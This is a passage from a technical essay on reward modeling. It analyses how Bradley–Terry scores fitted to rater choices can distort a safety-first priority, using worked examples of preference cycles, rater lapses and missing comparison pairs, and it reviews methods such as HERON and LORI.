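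In that test, 30.7% of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 19.9% expected if the students had transitive preferences and chose with some randomness. None of the students had noticed the cycles. On seeing the record, one said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but called the threshold rule reasonable once Tversky explained it.

Tversky picked the students and designed the options to bring out cycles, so these figures don't show how common cycles are. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that early replications supported his other experiment, which used small gambles, but later research cast doubt on it. Regenwetter and two colleagues concluded that people's choices fit preferences that vary but are transitive at any given time. This dispute is about people's own tastes, but a rater who carefully applies a guideline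 with a threshold will choose in cycles whatever their tastes are, because the cycle comes from the rule.

Language models that act as raters may apply thresholds of their own. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) tested 20 open-weight models on Tversky's gambles and some similar ones. Of 6,000 sets of three gambles, 330 produced preference cycles, 222 of them in the direction that a threshold rule predicts. Choosing a gamble is very different from judging a response, so this is only a hint that an AI judge might treat small differences in harm as ties without being told to.

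A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle when every rater is consistent. If one rater ranks three responses X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then two raters prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Raters who put different criteria first could disagree in this way.

### Preference models that allow cycles

Some researchers drop the single score. In Nash learning, Munos and colleagues train a model that reads two responses together and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. This model can predict that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C.

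But then no response is best, so there is no score to maximise. Training instead aims for a Nash equilibrium, a language model whose responses people would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival. If A, B and C were the only options, the model would write each a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. The most harmful response would then make up a third of the output, even though the guideline was meant to put harmlessness first. Comparing every pair also takes more computation. Nine responses need nine scores from a reward model but 36 comparisons from a model that reads pairs.

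Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reduce that cost with a "general preference model", which reads each response once and gives it several numbers. In the simplest version response i gets two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the log odds that people prefer i to j are

aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

If b is the same for every response, this becomes b(aᵢ − aⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model. If b varies, the responses can form a cycle in which each one beats the next and the last beats the first.

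The team tested this on cycles that it built from ratings of honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following. On new pairs from the same data, the general preference model predicted 100% of choices correctly. A Bradley–Terry model got between 50.0% and 62.9%, about as expected, since a single score can get at most two of the three choices in a cycle right. Because the team constructed the cycles, the result doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary labels. The extra numbers brought no clear gain on the safety part of RewardBench. With the larger of two base models, the Bradley–Terry version scored 91.5% and the others scored between 90.7% and 91.6%.

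Training a language model still requires one number per response, so Zhang and colleagues average each response's log odds of being preferred over a set of other responses. In a symmetrical cycle, A's win over C cancels its loss to B, so A, B and C all average zero. The preference model has learned the cycle, but the training signal scores all three responses equally, as Bradley–Terry does. The language models trained this way also tended to write longer responses, averaging 3,249 tokens in one run, compared with 1,969 with a Bradley–Terry reward model.

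### Which guidelines a score can follow

One score can represent a guideline that sorts each response into a safety category before comparing helpfulness, as the judge's prompt in *ETA* nearly does. It can also represent Banerjee's rule if "equally harmless" means in the same fixed category. But a judge who can't detect small differences in harm will call the responses equally harmless, unintentionally applying a threshold. This is likely wherever a guideline leaves the rater to interpret words such as "equally" and "slightly". Many written priorities are therefore probably closer to InstructGPT's rule with exceptions than to Debreu's continuous scales.

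Safety labels are usually coarse. If raters only mark responses as safe or unsafe, a single score with a modest M can represent the priority, and neither Debreu's theorem nor the cycle rules it out. But this only establishes that a suitable score exists. The reward model still has to learn it from choices, and Munos and colleagues cite a case in which fitted scores get the order wrong even though the preferences are transitive.

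In a small example of this, response P is harmless but unhelpful, Q is mildly harmful but very helpful, and R is seriously harmful and not very helpful. The guideline ranks P first, Q second and R third. Raters choose P over Q only 55% of the time, because Q is so helpful that many of them depart from the guideline. They choose Q over R 95% of the time and P over R 80% of the time. The majority follows the guideline on every pair.

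When raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, Q wins 45 + 95 = 140 and P wins 55 + 80 = 135. The fitted model therefore scores Q above P, even though P wins their direct comparison, because Q beats R by a larger margin than P does. It predicts that 52% of raters would choose Q over P, when only 45% did.

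## What does the Bradley–Terry loss learn from labels that follow a priority?

If raters never make mistakes, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of safe and unsafe responses grows, so the training settings determine where the gap stops. If raters sometimes make mistakes, the loss is lowest at a particular gap, whose size depends on how often they make them. The guideline doesn't set the size of the gap in either case.

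### Labels without mistakes

Suppose raters mark responses only as safe or unsafe and always choose the safe one. If the safe response's reward is higher by d, the loss for the pair is −log σ(d). The loss is 0.049 when d is 3, 0.0067 when d is 5 and 0.000045 when d is 10. Increasing d always lowers the loss, so no finite d minimises it.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, use sports teams to explain when the model has finite scores. Finite scores exist if and only if the teams cannot be split into two groups so that one group won every game between them. Perfect safety-first labels always fail this test, because the safe responses form a group that wins every comparison with the unsafe ones. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits the exact condition for a unique finite solution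 to Ernst Zermelo and to Lester Ford, who wrote in 1957. Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, before it was named after Bradley and Terry, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

Butler and Whelan also worked out the best fit when the condition fails. The model gives the winning group a probability of 1 in every comparison with the losing group. Those comparisons then drop out of the calculation, and the remaining ones determine finite score gaps within each group. This fit has the form of a strict priority, in which safety decides first and helpfulness decides among responses that tie on safety. But a reward model that outputs finite scores can only approach this fit by widening the gap between the groups.

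How close it gets depends partly on the length of training. In the simplest case, the gap starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the downward slope of the loss. It reaches about 2.2 after 10 units of training, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000, so each tenfold increase adds roughly 2.3.

Regularisation also limits the gap by penalising large scores or gaps. One common form, the ridge penalty, grows with the square of the scores. For a single pair with gap d, adding 0.005d² to the loss gives a gap of 3.4, and adding 0.0005d² gives 5.2. If one step of helpfulness wins 75% of the time, it corresponds to a gap of 1.10. Safety is then worth about 3.1 steps of helpfulness under the first penalty and 4.8 under the second, although the labels are the same.

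*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) develops the alternative of adding invented results to the data. For example, if the safe response won all 20 comparisons, adding half a win for each side gives a gap of ln(20.5/0.5), or 3.7. If it won all 200 of 200, the same addition gives a gap of 6.0.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the drift towards probabilities of 1 as a failure and adds a penalty to keep the reward gap finite. The penalty makes sense for matters of taste, where a unanimous sample probably overstates how much people agree. But under a strict priority the safe response should win every time, so the penalty also limits certainty that the guideline intended.

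The same drift can magnify a mistake. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first two options 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. The third option wins that single comparison with probability 0.27, and if it does, the fitted model puts it infinitely far ahead of the first.

Reward models are vulnerable to this because raters usually compare each response only once. A network that relies on features shared by many responses can average out a single mistake, but a large network trained for long enough can memorise it. Zhu and colleagues cite the InstructGPT team's observation that a reward model's loss on new pairs can rise after one pass through the data, which gives developers a reason to stop early. Zhu and colleagues propose moving the labels towards the model's predictions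 after each pass, so that a pair compared only once has little influence.

### How lapses set the exchange rate

Now suppose that raters sometimes choose the unsafe response by mistake. If two responses are equally helpful and raters lapse at a rate e, the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 1 − e, so the gap is

d = ln((1 − e)/e)

A lapse rate of 5% gives a reward gap of ln 19, or 2.94, and a rate of 1% gives ln 99, or 4.60. Dividing that gap by the reward gap for one step of helpfulness gives the number of steps that make up for the loss of safety.

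| Lapse rate | Safety gap | Steps, if one step wins 75% of the time | Steps, if one step wins 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

In every row, the guideline told raters to put safety first, whatever the difference in helpfulness. Rater error determined how much extra helpfulness could outweigh a lack of safety in the model's scores. Suppose raters choose the unsafe response by mistake 5% of the time, and between two equally safe responses they choose the one that is one step more helpful 75% of the time. An unsafe response that is three steps more helpful than a safe one then gets the higher score, and the model predicts that 59% of raters would choose it.

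The last column implies that when raters judge helpfulness more consistently, each step of helpfulness counts for more, which weakens the priority unless the raters also lapse less often on safety. A developer who trained raters only to judge helpfulness better could end up with a reward model that gives up safety for smaller gains in helpfulness.

These figures assume that the score is the sum of a safety part and a helpfulness part, and that the data contain no conflict pairs. Suppose instead that a third of the pairs differ only in safety, a third differ only by one step of helpfulness, and a third are conflict pairs, in which the unsafe response is three steps more helpful than the safe one. Raters choose the safe response 95% of the time in the first and third groups, and the more helpful response 75% of the time in the second. The best fit then has a safety gap of about 4.2 and a helpfulness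 step of 0.60, so safety is worth 7.0 steps of helpfulness, compared with 2.7 without conflict pairs.

That fit ranks the conflict pairs correctly, but partly by giving helpfulness too little weight. It predicts that the more helpful of two equally safe responses would win 65% of the time, when the actual rate is 75%. It would also still score an unsafe response above a safe one if the unsafe response were eight steps more helpful.

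Whether a sum of two parts describes raters' choices well depends on why they lapse. If they lapse from inattention, the rate may stay at 5% however helpful the unsafe response is, and the sum describes their choices badly. If helpfulness tempts them, they may lapse more often as the difference in helpfulness grows. The exchange rate in the score could then accurately describe what the raters did, even though it departs from the guideline. Pairs of equally helpful responses can't distinguish these explanations.

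A few lapses have a large effect because the loss penalises confident errors heavily. At a gap of 4.60, a correct label adds 0.01 to the loss and a lapse adds 4.61. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, point out that flipping a label changes the log-likelihood by exactly the size of the gap. Flips between similar items therefore have little effect, while repeated errors between very different items compress the whole scale.

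Brocai and Becker tested this idea on AI judges. In a simulation, every judge agreed with human choices 60% of the time, but judges that made their errors on pairs of very different items produced much worse rankings. They then had six language models compare school texts and student essays, with each pair shown in both orders. A model's consistency on the most different pairs correlated at 0.90 with the quality of its ranking, compared with 0.25 for the most similar pairs. The test covered only 12 combinations of model and dataset, and none involved safety. Still, the argument suggests that an overall agreement rate is a poor guide to how well a reward model will learn a priority. Developers need to know how often raters lapse on pairs where the guideline gives a clear answer.

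### When raters never compare the conflict pair

A reward model can get the priority wrong even if it fits every comparison in its data exactly. Suppose a user asks how to get into someone else's email account, and there are three responses:

- a refusal, which is safe but unhelpful
- a working method, which is unsafe and helpful
- a botched method, which is unsafe and unhelpful

The guideline rates each response as safe or unsafe and puts safety first, so the right order is the refusal, then the working method, then the botched one. Raters choose the refusal over the botched method only 90% of the time, because some don't notice the harm in a method that fails. They choose the working method over the botched one 95% of the time, because it is easy to see which works. They never compare the refusal with the working method.

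If the botched method scores 0, the refusal scores ln 9, or 2.20, and the working method scores ln 19, or 2.94. These scores reproduce both percentages exactly. They also put the working method 0.75 ahead of the refusal, so the model predicts that raters would choose it over the refusal with probability 19/28, or 0.68. Most labels followed the guideline on both pairs that raters saw, but the model reverses the guideline's priority because raters made fewer mistakes about helpfulness than about safety.

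Testing the model on more pairs of the same two kinds would not reveal the problem. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, minimising the loss recovers the true choice probabilities only for kinds of pairs that occur in the data. For other pairs, the model's predictions depend on the assumption that log odds add across pairs.

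Now suppose raters compare the missing pair as often as the others and choose the refusal 90% of the time.

| Comparison | Raters | Fit without the third pair | Fit with the third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal over botched method | 90% | 90% | 97% |
| Working method over botched method | 95% | 95% | 88% |
| Refusal over working method | 90% | 32% | 83% |

The fit is no longer exact, but the order is right. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the refusal wins 180, the working method 105 and the botched method 15. Since every pair appears equally often, the scores rank the responses by those totals. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) presents a stronger result from Bühlmann and Huber (1963). If each item's total wins are all that matters for estimating its strength, the choices must follow a Bradley–Terry model.

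In this example, far fewer direct comparisons would be enough. The refusal and the working method tie when the third pair appears one-sixteenth as often as each of the others. If raters compared each of the first two pairs 100 times, seven direct comparisons with the same 90% win rate would put the refusal ahead. Filtering out even a modest number of conflict pairs, or telling raters to skip them, can therefore change which response scores higher.

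The inferred preference can also change sharply when the probabilities it is inferred from change slightly. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which the first item beats a third 99% of the time and the second beats the third 98% of the time, which implies that the first beats the second 67% of the time. The implied figure falls to 50% if training turns the 99% into 98.01%, and rises to 99.5% if training turns it into 99.99%. Safety labels are supposed to favour one response heavily, so a priority that the model has to infer from other comparisons may depend on differences too small for a developer to notice.

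Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, show that the random error in a gap depends on how well the data link the two items. They treat each comparison as a wire with one unit of electrical resistance, and the error depends partly on the resistance between the two items. With 100 comparisons on each side of the botched method, the resistance between the refusal and the working method is 0.02. Adding 100 direct comparisons cuts it to a third of that. But this result assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. In the email example, collecting more of the first two kinds of comparison would reduce the random error without correcting the wrong order.

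### What the loss recovers when the model is wrong

Once the data include the third pair, no set of scores matches all three percentages. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over all pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the raters' actual choice probability and the model's prediction. Each pair's weight is proportional to how often raters compared it, so if conflict pairs make up 1% of the data, they get 1% of the weight, however important they are to the guideline.

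More data does not remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on artificial choices, some of which fitted the Bradley–Terry model. With about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the choices that fitted the model and 6.6 points for those that did not. Both sets of scores were close to the same target, so the remaining difference arose because the model cannot represent the choices that did not fit.

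Pukdee and colleagues also offer a way to judge before training whether the Bradley–Terry model is suitable. It is suitable if the chosen and rejected responses are statistically independent given the prompt, as when one process writes good responses and a separate one writes bad responses. They warn that it may be unsuitable if the chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one. This warning would apply to a developer who pairs harmful answers with corrected versions.

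In another test, the team trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instructions from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety got 74.0% and 74.8% of the pairs right, while the model trained on UltraFeedback got 82.2%. The safety-related comparisons were only weakly related to those in the test. A reward model trained mostly on everyday requests might do poorly on safety comparisons, although the team didn't test that.

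#### Hidden context and the Borda count

Sometimes raters' choices don't fit one score because they depend on information the reward model doesn't have. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this information hidden context. It includes who the rater was, which criterion they applied and, under a guideline with exceptions, whether they considered the request high-stakes.

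They prove that if the data cover all pairs equally, the learned scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is named after a voting rule and is the average probability that raters prefer a response to the others. This is the total-wins rule again, but proved for any hidden context. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats the equivalence as an established result.

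The Borda count depends on which responses are in the pool. In the email example, suppose there are 17 slightly different botched methods instead of one, and raters compare all pairs equally often. The refusal beats each botched method 90% of the time, and the working method beats each one 95% of the time. The working method now has a higher average win rate than the refusal, although raters still choose the refusal over it 90% of the time. So comparing every pair equally often doesn't guarantee the guideline's order. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* cites work from 2025 that reweights the Bradley–Terry loss to make it robust to such near-copies.

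The Borda count also ignores how severe a harm is. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that in each hidden context, a response earns credit according to the share of other responses it beats. Suppose half of the labels come from raters who judge only helpfulness and half from raters who judge only harmlessness. A dangerous answer that beats 95% of the other responses on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness averages 57.5%. A refusal that beats 10% on helpfulness and 95% on harmlessness averages 52.5%, so the dangerous answer gets the higher score. The result would be the same if the answer were ten times more dangerous, as long as its rank on harmlessness didn't change.

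The learned order can still match the order of average quality, for example when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average quality from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Their experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic's project to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Half of its labels mark the more helpful and honest response, and half mark the more harmless one. The team trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. It then gave the models pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response higher.

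| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The 25.1% shows what can happen when one score has to combine labels that followed different criteria. Each label may have been correct under its own instructions, and the combined model still preferred a quarter of the harmful responses. The figure doesn't measure how often Bradley–Terry training breaks a stated priority, because nobody had told the raters to put harmlessness first.

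Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that output a range of scores for each response, which tends to be wider where the labels conflict. When they used a score near the bottom of that range, the best of these models preferred the harmful response 13.4% of the time, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. Using the low score makes the model more cautious where criteria conflict, but it is not a rule that puts harmlessness first.

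#### Features that leave out the difference

A reward model can also lack the features it needs to express the priority. For example, a model's only feature might be which of two responses is more detailed. In 90 of 100 comparisons, the requests are ordinary and the more detailed response wins 75% of the time. In the other 10, the more detailed response is dangerous and every rater rejects it. The more detailed response wins 67.5% of the time overall, so the model predicts a 67.5% chance that raters will choose it in any comparison, including those where it is dangerous.

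Real reward models have thousands of features, but the problem can also occur in models less crude than this one. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that are weighted sums of a fixed set of features. They found that the Bradley–Terry model and broad generalisations of it fail basic requirements from voting theory. Requirements studied in this setting include ranking A above B when everyone prefers A, and following the majority on each pair when a consistent ranking can do so. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a different way to fit such rewards that violates both requirements less often than Bradley–Terry does.

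*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that direct preference optimization has the same problem of combining conflicting preferences. This method trains a language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model, and uses an implicit reward difference in place of an explicit one.

### What margins and ties change

Besides multiplying each pair's loss by the recorded strength of preference, m, which runs from 1 to 3, the HelpSteer2 team tried subtracting m from the score gap:

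margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss = −m · log σ(d)

The margin loss requires a larger gap when the preference is stronger, while the scaled loss gives strong preferences more weight. With perfect labels, neither produces a finite gap, because both losses keep falling as d grows.

When raters sometimes lapse, adding a margin to the loss can strengthen or weaken the priority. Suppose raters lapse on 5% of safety comparisons, and a response that is one step more helpful wins 75% of the time. If every safety label, including the lapses, has a margin of 3 and every helpfulness label has a margin of 1, the learned reward gap is about 5.9 for safety and 1.8 for one step of helpfulness. Safety is then worth 3.3 steps of helpfulness, compared with 2.7 under the ordinary loss. If every label has a margin of 1, safety is worth only 2.2 steps, because the margin increases the smaller gap by a larger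 proportion.

The scaled loss leaves the safety gap at 2.94 if raters record lapses as strongly as correct labels. If correct labels have a strength of 3 and lapses a strength of 1, the gap rises to ln(0.95 × 3/0.05), or 4.04. The scaling therefore helps if raters are less sure when they are wrong, but not if the unsafe response impressed them so much that they marked it "much better".

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the margin loss raised accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench from 90.5% to 94.6%, and the scaled loss raised it to 93.2%. The margin loss lowered accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 80.3% to 78.5% and left overall accuracy unchanged. The raters' guideline didn't mention harmlessness, so the safety gains can't show that either loss preserves an order that puts harmlessness first.

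Ties also affect the gap. Butler and Whelan describe two ways to treat them. The simpler one counts a tie as half a win for each side, and the other gives ties their own probability, which is highest when the scores are equal. Under the simpler treatment, if raters choose the safe response 90% of the time and declare a tie the other 10%, the gap is 2.94, the same as with a 5% lapse rate. Forcing those raters to choose would have the same effect on average if they settled their ties at random.

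Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, extend this idea to degrees of preference. They replace the winner of each pair with a target z between 0 and 1:

loss = −z · log σ(d) − (1 − z) · log σ(−d)

Developers can train on ties instead of discarding them, because a tie's target of 0.5 pulls the two responses' scores together. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, replacing some of the other training pairs with ties improved the reward model.

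They set the target for "slightly better" at 0.75 and suggest telling raters that the label means 75% of people would prefer that response. This makes sense if people differ in their tastes, but it conflicts with a strict priority. If a rater calls a safe response "slightly better" because the other is only mildly harmful, the 0.75 target corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10. One step of helpfulness can then make up for the harm, although the guideline says that no amount of helpfulness should.

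## What happened when one score was fitted to choices that followed a priority?

Few researchers have fitted a single score to choices that follow a known priority, and those who came closest don't report how often the score ranks conflict pairs in the wrong order. Most report how well a system performs after training on the score. By that measure, scores learned from ordered labels do well, sometimes better than a hand-tuned weighted sum. One team fitted both a single score and two ordered rewards to the same choices. The ordered rewards predicted the choices slightly better, but they had an advantage unrelated to the ordering.

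### A program that labels in order

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, replaced the rater with a program, so no lapses could create an exchange rate. Their method, HERON, is for tasks with several measurable signals, such as queue length and waiting time at a traffic light. An expert ranks the signals by importance, and the program compares two runs of the system as follows:

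1. It takes the difference between the runs on the most important signal.
2. If the difference exceeds a margin, the better run wins.
3. Otherwise, the program moves to the next signal and repeats the test.
4. If no signal separates the runs, the program discards the pair.

The team set each margin to one standard deviation of the signal across the collected runs, then fitted a reward model to the remaining pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The model gives a reward to each step of a run, and the run's score is the sum of those rewards, with later steps counting for less.

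With a margin of one standard deviation, the top signal would decide only about half of the comparisons, because two random runs differ by less than that 52% of the time if the signal follows a normal distribution.

The margin also makes the rule a lexicographic semiorder, like the employer's rule in Tversky's example, so correct labels can form a cycle. A run that is 0.8 standard deviations worse than another on the top signal but 1.2 better on the second wins, because the difference on the top signal is within the margin. Such labels push a smooth score towards an exchange rate between the two signals, even though they are correct.

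### Traffic lights, computer programs and chat

The traffic test used a simulated two-by-two grid of intersections, with one agent controlling each. The six signals were queue length, waiting time, delay, emergency stops, light changes and the number of vehicles that got through.

The main alternative scaled the signals to comparable sizes and added them with weights β, β², β³ and so on down the ranking. With β = 0.1, one unit of the top signal counts as much as ten of the next, which is fairly close to a strict priority. With β = 1, all the signals count equally. The paper's main text gives β a range of 0.1 to 1.0, but its appendix starts at 0.3, where one unit of the top signal counts as much as only 3.3 of the next, so it is unclear whether the team tried the weights closest to a strict priority.

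HERON's agents did significantly better than those trained on the weighted sum. They even beat agents trained directly on the formula that the team used for evaluation:

vehicles through − 0.5 × (queue + waiting + delay) − 0.25 × emergency stops − light changes

But this formula is a weighted sum, so an agent that gave up a little of the top signal for large gains on the others could get a higher mark than one that kept strictly to the order. The result is good evidence that ordered labels can produce a useful reward, but not that the learned score preserved the order.

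In another traffic experiment, Bukharin and colleagues always ranked the number of vehicles first and changed which signal came second. The agents improved on whichever signal the team put second, so the learned score responded to the ranking. But a weighted sum would also respond to a change in one of its weights, so this doesn't show that the top signal kept its priority over the second.

The team also tracked how accurately the reward model predicted the program's labels. Accuracy fell sharply when the agents stopped acting at random and began to follow what they had learned, so the team kept retraining the reward model on new runs. The paper reports only overall accuracy. Breaking it down by which signal decided each label, and by whether a lower-priority signal conflicted with it, would have measured priority violations directly.

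For computer programs, HERON ranked the share of tests that a program passes first, then the type of error, then structural similarity to an expert's solution. The rivals used hand-written rewards. CodeRL's reward, for example, is −1.0 for a program that fails to compile, −0.6 for one that crashes, −0.3 for one that fails a test and +1.0 for one that passes them all. The team tried each method on 5,000 programming problems:

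| Reward | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 5 | Solved in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOCoder | 1.23% | 3.08% | 7.62% |
| CodeRL | 1.71% | 4.12% | 9.81% |
| HERON | 1.72% | 4.19% | 10.19% |

HERON's lead over CodeRL is tiny with one attempt and grows with more. The lead may not come entirely from the Bradley–Terry score, because the team multiplied that score by α^F before training on it. F is 3 for a program that passes every test, 2 for one that fails a test and 1 for one that produces an error, and the team chose α from 1, 2 and 3. With α = 3, the multipliers are 27, 9 and 3, so this step manually adds the top priority back into the reward.

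The multiplication works as intended only if the scores are positive. It would move a passing program from −0.1 to −2.7 and a crashing program from −0.5 to −1.5, which ranks the crashing program higher. Since the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, anyone who copies this step should first shift the scores above zero.

The language-model test used HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer2 in which people rated responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities. HERON ranked correctness first, followed by helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team trained a small model, Phi-2, on the resulting choices and compared its responses with those of a version trained only to imitate good answers. The HERON model won 64.6% of comparisons, averaged over four AI judges. Models trained on weighted sums won 57.1% with shrinking weights and 56.1% with equal weights.

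That gap of more than seven points may have little to do with the order. The HERON model was trained with direct preference optimization, while the others were trained with REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, so the test changed both the training method and the way the ratings were combined. The judges also didn't apply the order. The team asked one of them, Claude 3 Sonnet, for the most correct, helpful and harmless response, without ranking those qualities.

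### A strict order over legal answers

More recently, in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) applied a strict order of priority, without a margin, to language-model responses. They started with 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Four language models answered each question using sets of ten passages, and half of the sets lacked the passage with the answer. An AI judge assessed the responses, and a fixed rule turned its assessments into choices.

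If the passages contained the answer, the rule compared the responses on whether they attempted one, then on how well the passages supported them, then on correctness and finally on completeness, stopping at the first difference. If the passages didn't contain the answer, the rule ranked a refusal above any attempt. (*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) builds safety-first labels in a similar way for one of its baselines.) After dropping ties, the team had 1,220 of the original 3,600 pairs.

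| What decided the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Attempting an answer when the passages contained one | 610 |
| Refusing when they did not | 347 |
| Support from the passages | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

Franzone and colleagues trained language models on these pairs with direct preference optimization and used the log-probability of a response as its single score. One model, Ministral-8B, ranked 59.3% of held-out pairs correctly before training and 61.9% after training on the legal pairs. Accuracy reached 84.9% when the team rewrote responses to balance their lengths and added pairs from a general dataset.

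Length was a serious problem in the original pairs. When the refusal should have won, refusals averaged 12 tokens (words or parts of words) and attempts averaged 104. When the attempt should have won, refusals averaged 11 tokens and attempts averaged 94. A score that adds up log-probabilities tends to favour short responses, because every extra token lowers the total.

The rewriting also changed what many pairs tested. In pairs where an attempted answer should have beaten a refusal, the team replaced the short refusal with a confident answer that ignored the passages. Both responses then attempted an answer, so the pair tested whether the passages supported the answer instead of testing the top-priority criterion. The team rewrote held-out pairs in the same way, so the higher accuracy may partly reflect the model's ability to detect rewritten text.

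Even without the rewriting, overall accuracy would be a poor measure of accuracy on conflict pairs. The judge rated support, correctness and completeness only for attempts, so none of these lower criteria could favour a refusal. A conflict was possible only in pairs decided by support or correctness. That leaves at most 31 of the 280 held-out pairs, and the paper doesn't report how many of those were conflicts.

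The results do suggest that the model learned the lowest priority, completeness, less well. On a separate general test, the trained model chose a correct refusal over an unsupported attempt 78% of the time, up from 30% before training. But it chose the more complete response only 50% of the time when answering questions and 45% when summarising, which is no better than guessing. Franzone and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of completeness pairs, which refusal pairs outnumber by 25 to 1 in the legal data. The score also tends to be higher for short responses, which probably contributed.

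A strict order makes such a shortage likely, because the last criterion decides a pair only when all the others tie. HERON reduced this problem by using wide margins, and roughly equal shares of the traffic decisions were made at each level, but this required ignoring many differences on the more important signals.

### Two ordered rewards instead of one score

Hüyük and colleagues fit several rewards and keep them in order. Their method, called LORI, compares A and B on each reward separately, with three possible results:

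P(A better on reward i) = σ(αᵢ(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − εᵢ))

P(B better on reward i) = σ(αᵢ(rᵢ(B) − rᵢ(A) − εᵢ))

P(tie on reward i) = 1 − P(A better on reward i) − P(B better on reward i)

Here rᵢ(A) is A's score on reward i. The threshold εᵢ is the lead at which A has an even chance of counting as better. The number αᵢ sets how consistent the choices are, from pure chance at zero to almost no randomness when it is large. With two rewards, the full model is

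P(A preferred) = P(A better on reward 1) + P(tie on reward 1) × P(A better on reward 2)

The second reward therefore matters only to the extent that the first is likely to tie. A third reward would add a term that requires both of the others to tie. With a single reward and a threshold of zero, LORI becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

For example, let reward 1 be harmlessness and reward 2 helpfulness, with α = 4 and ε = 1 for both. If A leads by 0.5 on harmlessness and B leads by 2 on helpfulness, harmlessness probably ties and the model predicts B 86% of the time. If A leads by 2 on harmlessness, the chance of a tie falls to 1.8%, and B's chance of being chosen can't exceed that, however helpful B is. In a Bradley–Terry model that adds harmlessness and helpfulness, enough helpfulness can bring B's chance arbitrarily close to 100%.

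The probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A can add up to less than 1, because the two options can tie on every reward. This affects the cycle that Hüyük and colleagues use to show that one reward is not enough. They state that each of three options beats the next with a probability above one half, but their formula gives 0.48, 0.48 and 0.55. All three exceed one half only if the remaining ties are split evenly, which gives 0.53, 0.53 and 0.56.

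LORI learns the rewards, their order of priority and the thresholds together by adjusting them to make the observed choices more probable, so the order does not have to be specified in advance.

#### Simulated cancer treatment

In their first experiment, Hüyük and colleagues simulated patients whose treatment shrinks a tumour but also lowers their white blood cell count. The simulated expert's first priority was an average count of at least 5, and the second was a small tumour. All counts above 5 were equally good. The expert's choices followed the LORI model with some randomness, so a lead of 0.2 on a reward counted as better 90% of the time.

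The team fitted each method to 1,000 choices and tested it on 1,000 more, repeating the experiment five times. LORI, which uses two ordered rewards, predicted 92.4% (±2.7 points) of the new choices, while a single score predicted 89.1% (±0.6 points). LORI's 3.3-point advantage is not much larger than the uncertainty in its figure.

Besides the ordering, the models differed in the shape of their reward functions. The single score was a weighted sum of cell count and tumour size, while each of LORI's rewards could level off at a learned maximum, as the expert's first priority did at a cell count of 5. A single score that could also level off might have closed some of the gap, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of ordering from the benefit of a more suitable curve.

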